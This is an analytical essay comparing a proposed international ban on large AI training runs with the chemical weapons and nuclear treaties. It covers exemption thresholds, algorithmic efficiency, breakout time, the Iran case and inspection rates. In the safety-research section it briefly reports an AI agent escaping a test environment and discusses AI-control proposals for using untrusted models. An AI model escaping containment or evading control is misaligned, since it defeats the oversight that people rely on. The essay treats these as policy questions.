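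The Novichok case offers some evidence of how much expert judgement influences governments. Russia eventually dropped one group of chemicals after the OPCW's staff found that the group did not qualify for Schedule 1, even though Russia was then in a bitter dispute with Britain and its allies over Salisbury. In 2011, however, the scientific advisers could do nothing because the evidence about Novichoks was missing or secret. An AI panel would need access to unreleased models inside companies and military laboratories, and governments would have to promise to obey its rulings before they knew whose project the rulings would affect.

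A panel that rules only on existing systems also leaves developers unsure whether a planned system will be allowed. It could reduce this uncertainty by giving advance rulings, as some tax authorities do for companies planning unusual transactions. A laboratory would submit its training plan and receive a written answer before paying for the training run. The experts could judge familiar kinds of projects by comparing the plan with earlier models of similar size and design. For a radically new method they would have no such models to compare, so they would have to refuse the plan or guess whether the resulting system would be forbidden.

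## Is there a small amount of AI research that is safe to exempt?

A panel could rule in advance on a few large training plans, but not on every student's experiment, so a tiered ban on AI also needs a bottom tier where people may work without asking anyone. In the CWC, that tier lets a medical or research laboratory make up to 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without declaring it. In MIRI's draft, it covers any training run under 10^22 FLOP. The CWC's exemption depends on facts about poison that may not hold for AI.

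### Why the treaty can tolerate 100 grams

A hundred grams of sarin is dangerous. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a few litres of impure sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. But the CWC mainly exists to stop armies from fighting with gas, which takes far more. The parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, including some 40,000 held by Russia. The one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that a country may lawfully hold is 1/72,000 of that total, and 100 grams is a ten-thousandth of a tonne.

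The harm sarin can do grows with the amount, and making large amounts takes a factory. German chemists first made sarin in 1938, and several armies had learned to mass-produce it before governments wrote the treaty, so a cancer laboratory that makes 50 grams today teaches nobody how to build an arsenal.

A limit in grams would be pointless for germs because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have a million descendants in ten hours. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, therefore sets no numerical limits. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes cannot justify. It also has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979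 anthrax leaked from one of its military plants and killed more than 60 people.

AI resembles chemistry in that large-scale work needs large facilities. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, much as a chemical arsenal takes factories, and a small model does not grow into a large one overnight. But AI resembles biology in how easily its products spread. Finished weights copy as easily as germs multiply, and a better training method spreads even more easily because it can fit in a short paper. Unlike a laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin, one that finds a way to train models with a third of the computation lets every other laboratory do three times as much training within its exemption. Small experiments might also supply the knowledge needed to build superintelligence, which nobody yet has.

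AI is therefore closer to biology for the purpose of an exemption. How much this matters depends on how quickly methods improve and whether anyone can improve them with few chips.

### How fast the computation needed is falling

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most quoted estimate. It compared about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. A 2025 study cited in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) put the factor at about 6. The results for different families of models ranged from 2 to 50, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

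MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found much faster gains. For each level of ability, it tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least training computation. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

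MIRI's figures are for catching up, or matching an ability that an earlier model already had. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make this very quick. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's ability and used 3 per cent of the computation. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so anyone could distil them within the exempt tier. But distillation alone does not take a model beyond the one it learned from, so it mainly spreads existing abilities.

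All these estimates are shaky. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, tests become too easy within a few years, and developers tune models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that at one ability level, the few available models imply an absurd gain of 30,000 times a year. The article's own estimate is a factor of 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50. In a simpler comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on a general knowledge test. The article calculates that this implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

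### When an exempt run catches up with a forbidden one

The prohibition in MIRI's draft starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the exempt limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an exempt run matches an earlier 10^24 run after *t* years, where:

*r*^*t* = 100, so *t* = log 100 / log *r*

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^22 run matches an earlier 10^24 run |
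|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 16 times | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

If efficiency tripled every year, then a little over four years into the ban, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100 chips could do in one week what would have taken it two years at the start.

Ordinary products already exceed 10^24 FLOP, so matching a run of that size would not be a catastrophe. The danger depends on how much computation it would take to build a superintelligence, which nobody knows. Suppose it would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. An exempt run would have to become 100,000 times more efficient to match that. This would take about 10.5 years if efficiency tripled every year, 6.4 years if it grew sixfold, and 4.2 years if it grew 16-fold. Scher and colleagues think a halt might last for decades. If past trends continued under the ban, a fixed exemption would not stay safe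 that long, even at the slowest of these rates.

### Do the gains reach small runs?

The calculation assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. The 2024 estimate of a threefold gain each year implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested.

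They think scale explains most of the gap. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage grew to several hundred times. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times at that scale, or about 2.1 times a year. At that rate, it would take about six years before an exempt run could match an earlier 10^24 run.

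This is less reassuring than it looks, because the 2023 scale in their study is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly above MIRI's exempt limit. The modest gains appeared in runs of around 10^16 FLOP, a millionth of what MIRI would exempt. An exempt run is therefore large enough to benefit from much of the progress they measured. Their figures for the larger scale are uncertain, because they extrapolated from far smaller models and did not test recent gains from better data or from training models to reason.

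### Are AI researchers short of chips or ideas?

Past trends might not continue under a ban. If researchers need huge experiments to find better methods, a limit on training would also slow the discovery of methods that make the limit less effective. Gundlach and colleagues expect something like this, because a method that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in a small test.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation that went into each. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to either eight H100 chips or the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments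 in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 1/250 of the amount allowed under MIRI's exemption.

Barnett warns that he counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a University of Chicago team that came to a less worrying conclusion. The team reviewed the literature, ran its own small tests, and found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate.

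Both findings can be right, because coming up with an idea takes less compute than showing that it works at the frontier. But someone who wants to make exempt runs more powerful only has to show that a method works at 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI's draft would allow that. The draft limits the size of an exempt run but not the number of runs, so a laboratory with 16 H100s could run about 50 full-sized tests a year.

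Economists ask whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In the basic model, computation and labour were good substitutes. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour was nearly useless without extra computation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the evidence inconclusive. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computation on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The estimate shows that a rich company uses a lot of computation for research, but not that a poorer one would make no progress.

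AI systems could also do the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that current AI does not speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, but they think this speed-up is growing. If existing models became good researchers, MIRI's draft would allow people to run them and to test the models' ideas in exempt runs.

### What it would cost to keep the exemption safe

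The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. MIRI's draft lets the technical body adjust the limits, and MIRI adds that the body's director-general can make emergency changes that last up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the body would have to divide the limit by 3 every year to keep the same abilities out of the exempt tier. After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip performs in a day and a half. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to one chip in about two and a half years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that any system short of a draconian one would last only a few years on this path, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

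Governments could also extend MIRI's whitelist of approved techniques, which covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to smaller runs. A student could train a small model freely with approved methods but would need permission to try a new one. Inspectors would have to read the code to check this, so the work would no longer be exempt in the way that 50 grams of sarin is. Small laboratories would also have to wait for approval of harmless improvements, such as a better way to train a program that reads X-rays.

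The third remedy is to restrict research, as MIRI's draft does. Scher and colleagues worry about three kinds of progress. Steady improvement would gradually weaken the limits on computation, but governments could anticipate it. A single invention like the transformer could bring two years of progress at once, with little warning. And an approach unlike today's AI might need so little computation that the limits would never apply to it. Barnett expects governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and he considers past efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse.

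Banning AI research would go further than either treaty. The CWC forbids developing chemical weapons but lets chemists study toxic compounds, and the NPT does not forbid any branch of physics.

### Ordinary computer science and the nuclear precedent

One objection is that such a ban would also restrict ordinary computer science. For example, a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers helps weather forecasters, game designers and AI companies. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied needed almost no computation, and these are largely software engineering of this kind.

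MIRI's draft allows research on specific applications, but the transformer shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper on machine translation. A regulator would probably have classed translation as a specific application, so the rule could have allowed the research that produced one of the most important AI inventions of the decade.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments have restricted knowledge before, and cite the secrecy rule in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act let officials release information that was safe, and in 1954 Congress loosened the rules so that a civilian nuclear industry could grow. Under a 1951 law, American agencies can also order inventors to keep a patent application secret if it affects national security, and they have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. Under MIRI's draft, officials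 would likewise advise researchers on which work is forbidden and run a secure channel for people who make a forbidden discovery by accident.

These precedents show that such laws are possible, but they are weaker evidence that the laws would work for AI. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled whether the secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI because it is software. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but in 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad.

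Nuclear secrecy was also easier because it began early, when governments employed most of the experts, and because anyone who learned the secret still needed uranium or plutonium. AI researchers have published their methods for years, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so ending public funding and publication would slow the work even if some continued in secret. They also suggest paying researchers to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after 1994. Their argument is plausible for large teams but much less so for a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

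### Safety research as protective work

Some researchers need dangerous systems to learn how to defend against them. Their position is similar to that of a defence laboratory that tests gas masks, which the CWC's 100-gram exemption does not cover.

The same approach could work for AI safety. Much safety research would not need special permission, because researchers could study existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. A team that wanted to train a stronger model to see whether it deceives its users could be treated like the defence laboratory. Each country could have one declared site for this work, where inspectors could examine the methods and even the smallest training run would have to be declared. MIRI's draft has a looser version of this in its exceptions for safety tests.

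The comparison is weak in two ways. First, safety research on AI often makes AI more useful, whereas testing a mask doesn't make VX any deadlier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, came partly from safety research and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Second, AI agents can get out of containment by themselves, as OpenAI's did from a test environment in July, whereas nerve agent stays in its flask unless someone opens it.

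A more ambitious plan would use AI systems to do the safety research. The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris have proposed getting useful work even from models that nobody fully trusts, and AIs might then do ten years' worth of humanity's labour in one year. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if done very cautiously, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to use. If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right, a strict ban could delay the research that would let governments lift it. The drafters of the CWC never faced this choice, because governments can develop better gas masks without developing better poisons.

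### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the main assumption directly by repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. A well-funded university could afford a few runs at the top of that range. The experiments would need to include better data and the later stages of training, which the original study mostly left out. If 2026 methods needed only a few times less computation than 2023 methods to reach the same performance at that scale, the exemption would last much longer than the table's estimate.

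AI companies already hold other useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes randomised trials as a next step, which could show how much research progress depends on computation. For example, an organiser could give similar research teams the same problem but different amounts of computation, and compare the improvements they find.

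An inspectorate could also hold a yearly contest to train the best model with 10^22 FLOP, and run it in secure facilities so that the winning methods do not spread. If the winning models improved slowly from year to year and stayed far behind those already in public use, governments could renew the exemption for another year. If the winning models began to do the work of AI researchers, governments would have to lower the limit before the next contest.

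## Does permitted use bring a country closer to the banned thing?

Even a very strict limit on small training runs would leave large data centres in operation, because MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models. A country could lawfully own 100,000 AI chips to serve customers and then use them to train a forbidden model. Arms control specialists use the word latency for how close a state is to a banned thing because of what it lawfully has. Greater latency means a shorter breakout time. Uranium is the best-studied case because physicists can calculate most of the distance to a weapon.

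### How much of the work reactor fuel already contains

Enrichment separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238, and physicists measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). About 143 kg of natural uranium contains one kilogram of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent contains the same amount in 20 kg, so the plant has already removed most of the uranium-238. At 20 per cent, the kilogram is in 5 kg of material, and at 60 per cent it is in 1.7 kg.

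Most of the enrichment work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches reactor grade. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), calculates that producing a kilogram of uranium at 93 per cent, the level bomb designers are said to prefer, takes 202 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium but only 58 from reactor fuel. About 71 per cent of the work is already done when uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment, and 97 per cent when it reaches 60 per cent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) gives a figure of about 90 per cent for uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

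The table extends Holdren's assumptions to a whole bomb, assuming that 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent is enough for one. The last column is for a single cascade (a chain of linked centrifuges) of 175 Iranian IR-6 machines. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) estimates from IAEA reports that such a cascade performs 912 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Share of work already done | Uranium needed | Time for one cascade |
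|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 5.8 tonnes | 5.5 years |
| 5 per cent | 71 per cent | 490 kg | 19 months |
| 20 per cent | 90 per cent | 118 kg | 6.5 months |
| 60 per cent | 97 per cent | 39 kg | 53 days |

Goldston calculates only 25 days when starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent. His figures are consistent with a plant that leaves about 20 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, which speeds up enrichment but uses more of the stock.

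A lawful stock of enriched uranium shortens breakout time because the country has already done some of the enrichment in the open. Civilian plants shorten it further by adding capacity. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that fuel one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 simple bombs a year, or twice as many of a more efficient design. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider a commercial plant that rearranges one-eighth of its capacity and feeds it with ten days' worth of stored reactor fuel. The plant could make 17 significant quantities in a month, which is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of bomb-ready material.

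These times cover only getting the material. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for making a bomb once the material is ready. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, add that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and rushed to build a bomb, probably because it would risk being detected and attacked before it succeeded. They think a secret plant is the more likely route, and a stock of material makes that route easier too, because the plant can be smaller.

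### Iran, from 2002 to the present war

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003, which included work on fitting a nuclear payload to a missile. In 2009 a second secret enrichment plant became public, at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

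In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, hold no more than 300 kg of low enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use), run only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at Natanz, and accept much wider inspection. The Obama administration said these limits lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

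The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then abandoned them one at a time. According to Lincy and Milhollin, it raised enrichment to 4.5 per cent in July 2019, to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Lincy and Milhollin estimated that it could enrich enough for five bombs in about a week.

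On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined on 21 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's key sites, but a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later settled on one to two years (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions.

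The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked targets across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. In March, its foreign minister offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports in April. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), a memorandum in June would have required Iran to at least dilute that uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, but not a permanent end to them. The memorandum collapsed, partly over shipping in the strait, and the blockade resumed in July.

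In September 2026 the IAEA's board again referred Iran to the Security Council, but by November inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it has never inspected.

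Iran and the United States were still exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan in late November, according to Yeni Safak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. On 4 December Iran's president said his country was ready for dialogue, and Trump suggested that large-scale strikes could soon resume, according to Swan's *Trump calls Iran war's political toll a 'small price to pay'*.

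Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. Iran Watch, which published Lincy and Milhollin's timetable, estimated less than a month if Iran could recover most of the uranium and some centrifuges, and several years if it could recover little or nothing. Holdren estimates that a quarter of the old uranium stock and 1 per cent of the old centrifuges could produce enough material for three bombs in four and a half months. The 60 per cent uranium could also be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but the bomb would be much heavier or the explosion smaller.

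### A right abused or a right denied?

One reading of this history is that Iran abused the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT. It hid both of its main enrichment plants and worked on a warhead. Its only power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on fuel that Russia supplies and takes back after use, so Iran had no immediate need to make its own. Some research reactors use highly enriched fuel, and Iran said it wanted 60 per cent uranium for medical isotopes, but 440 kg of it is very hard to explain that way.

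Iran's defenders reply that the other powers denied it a right that the treaty protects. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, and in 2015 Iran accepted far tighter limits than the treaty requires. It was keeping to them when the United States withdrew from the deal. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, then bombed plants that were under IAEA safeguards. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), Iran, Russia and China blame the attacks for the loss of inspectors' access.

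The concealment is strong evidence that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to build one by 2025. In March 2025 American intelligence chiefs told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb, although Lincy and Milhollin note that in 2024 the agencies had dropped an older, firmer statement about its weapons research. The defenders' case is strongest for the years after 2018, when Iran abandoned limits it had accepted in exchange for sanctions relief that the United States had already withdrawn.

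Latency makes a dispute like this hard to resolve, because a country that wants a bomb later and a country that wants bargaining power now would both build up the same stock. Under a rule like the CWC's, which requires quantities to fit a permitted purpose, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would itself have been a breach. The NPT has no such rule, so governments argued about Iran's intentions until some of them bombed the country.

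### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

Political scientists have looked for a pattern beyond Iran. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 study, *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. Comparing countries year by year, he found that those with more cooperation were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. He argued that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper, so leaders who feel unsafe find it more tempting.

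Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined aid from the IAEA, using data from the early 1970s to 2001. The agency funds projects in medicine and farming as well as in nuclear fuel. Countries that received help with fuel-cycle work such as uranium processing were more likely to have weapons programmes.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. It found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or get the bomb. He agrees that such programmes add technical ability. But they also attract attention, so outsiders are more likely to notice secret weapons work, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

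These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. An agreement may cover anything from training doctors to building a reactor, and a power station does not enrich uranium. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, also from 2009, looked only at sensitive help, such as building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and found that countries which received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Together, the studies suggest that the danger lies mainly in the technology that makes bomb material, and much less in reactors.

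Several replies weaken even that conclusion. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear help, so the ambition may come before the aid, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two. Few countries have tried to build a bomb, and Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that researchers disagree about when those programmes began. Jacques Hymans argued from the case of Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation can hold back a weapons programme by giving talented scientists the chance to leave for jobs abroad.

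Studies of official aid also miss technology that leaks. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the centrifuge from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took the designs from a civilian Dutch programme while working for a contractor. A study that looked only at whether the Netherlands sought a bomb would count that programme as harmless.

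For AI, Miller's two effects would probably work for a country that rents its computing power from abroad, since its supplier could notice a change in use and cut off access. They would work less well for the United States or China. The AI equivalent of an enrichment plant is also much more common, because every large data centre has the kind of hardware that trains models.

### How quickly a data centre could switch

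MIRI assumes that an H100 chip achieves 990 trillion operations a second, which is half its advertised peak at low precision. At that speed, 100,000 chips perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.8 hours, and 10^26 in about 12 days. The table gives times for three cluster sizes.

| Linked H100 chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
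|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 weeks | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 3,200 | 9 hours | 4 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

The IAEA's one-month detection goal would be too slow for AI training runs. In a month, 100,000 chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP run about 250 times or a 10^26 FLOP run twice, so an inspector who came every four weeks could miss an entire run.

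However, the arithmetic covers only the final run. Engineers first need data, working code and a tested method, and large runs often crash and have to be restarted. If OpenAI's estimated spending in 2024 is typical, nine-tenths of research computation goes to experiments. On that basis, the experiments behind a 10^26 run would keep the same 100,000 chips busy for another 105 days. The owner would also have to take the chips away from paying customers, who would notice the loss.

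A team could do some of this preparation before the breakout by writing the code and testing it on a few permitted chips. Lincy and Milhollin similarly expect a country to make the non-nuclear parts of a bomb in a small laboratory while it enriches uranium. Existing models also give a head start, somewhat as reactor fuel does for a bomb. Training them further on 100,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit on such training in 17 minutes.

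The bigger omission is the distance from these FLOP figures to superintelligence, which is unknown. The arithmetic gives the time needed to break a rule, but the time needed to become dangerous might be far longer or, if methods improve a lot, shorter.

A country with enough bomb-grade uranium still has to shape the metal and assemble a weapon, which gives other governments some weeks to respond. A finished AI model, however, can run as soon as training ends, and its owner can copy it to other sites within hours. Scher and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that keeping chips in use may make breakout time too short, but they accept that risk.

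### Ways to lengthen the time

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal chose a breakout time of one year and worked backwards to limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium. Negotiators of an AI agreement could do the same. If they wanted a training run of 10^26 operations to take at least a year, they would have to limit each linked group of chips to about 3,200 H100s. But Iran had only one power reactor, with fuel supplied from abroad, while many companies would want far more than 3,200 chips to serve their customers. So most proposals try to make large numbers of chips less useful for training.

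Limits on the links between AI chips would be the closest equivalent to limits on the piping in an enrichment plant. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but the operator has to change how the cascades feed each other. Similarly, chips that train a large model must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while a finished model can run on a few chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND research institute described a "fixed set" of chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with any others.

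If a model has a trillion weights and each group of chips must send out one byte per weight after every training step, each exchange takes about 2.2 hours over a link of one gigabit a second. A run of 10,000 steps would spend two and a half years waiting for these exchanges. But in 2023 a Google DeepMind team reported a method called DiLoCo that matched ordinary training of small models with 500 times less communication. If that worked at this scale, the waiting would fall to less than two days. Slow links also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of practice answers, because separate groups of chips can do much of that work independently.

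A second approach is to make chips that can only run models, not train them. The nuclear counterpart is a research reactor that uses low enriched fuel, so its owner never holds bomb-grade uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that reactors with less enriched fuel produce more plutonium, so the danger partly moves from the fuel to the waste. Inference-only chips might have a similar problem, because they could still generate training data for a new model or run AI systems that do research. Many chips now sold for inference could also train models, though less efficiently. A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits would be much safer in this respect, but its owner would have to replace it to get a better model.

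Countries could also receive access to models instead of chips, as some of the benefits in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would allow. Russia's fuel service for the Bushehr reactor similarly gives Iran electricity without an enrichment plant or a stock of plutonium in spent fuel. A country that rented a model over the internet would own no large cluster, so it would have no breakout time to measure. But its supplier could cut it off, and Holdren lists protection against such a cut-off among Iran's possible reasons for enriching uranium. Renting also wouldn't reduce the supplier's own latency, which would grow as more of the world's chips moved to its territory.

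The last measure is to put the chips in a few known places. The 2015 deal confined Iran's enrichment to Natanz, and MIRI's draft would move clusters above 16 H100s into monitored facilities. With fewer sites, inspectors have less to watch and other governments know where to look if something goes wrong. But consolidation by itself can shorten breakout, because 100,000 chips in one building need only fast cables to work together, while a thousand clusters of 100 chips in different cities would be awkward to combine. A treaty that consolidates chips would therefore also have to limit the links between them.

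### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Inspectors could settle part of the Iranian dispute by finding and measuring the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If all 440 kg were still in the tunnels and rubble, the claim that Iran has been dashing for a bomb would be much weaker. If a large part had gone to a hidden plant, it would be hard to maintain that Iran only wanted to exercise its rights. The measurement could not show why Iran made the stock.

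AI chip suppliers could record which countries buy chips, which rent access, and which later start training large models. Comparing buyers with renters would have the same flaw as the nuclear studies, since countries that already plan to train large models will prefer to buy. Suppliers could reduce the flaw by drawing lots to decide which of several similar applicants gets chips first, then comparing those countries with the ones still waiting.

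Breakout time is easier to test. A company could take a data centre that serves customers and, with inspectors present, switch it to training a harmless model of an agreed size. The clock would run from the order to the finished weights, so it would include set-up and crashes, which the arithmetic leaves out. The company could repeat the exercise with limited links and the best low-communication methods. Fairly frequent visits might catch a breakout that took several weeks, but inspectors would have to watch the chips continuously if it took only a day or two.

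## Can inspectors tell permitted from forbidden activity?

Watching chips continuously helps only if inspectors know where the chips are and can tell a training run from ordinary commercial use. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have faced versions of both problems for decades. They have done well at declared sites but much worse at finding hidden ones.

### A year of inspections

At the end of 2024, 80 countries had a total of 5,502 chemical sites that they must declare under the CWC, according to OPCW (2025). Inspectors made 200 visits to such sites that year, and they visited sites in the most dangerous tier most often.

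| Tier | Sites open to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Share visited | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 229 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 755 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 98 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 1,141 |

At that pace, a Schedule 1 facility gets a visit about every two and a half years, and a plant that makes unlisted chemicals about every 32 years. Inspectors took samples on only six of the 200 visits. They recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. This is fairly good evidence that declared plants comply, but much weaker evidence that nobody is cheating, because a government that wanted a secret stock of sarin would probably make it at an undeclared site.

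Nuclear inspectors visit far more often than chemical weapons inspectors. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places, an average of more than two per place. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the IAEA reported in 2025 that it can no longer draw a conclusion about countries that keep the original small quantities protocol.

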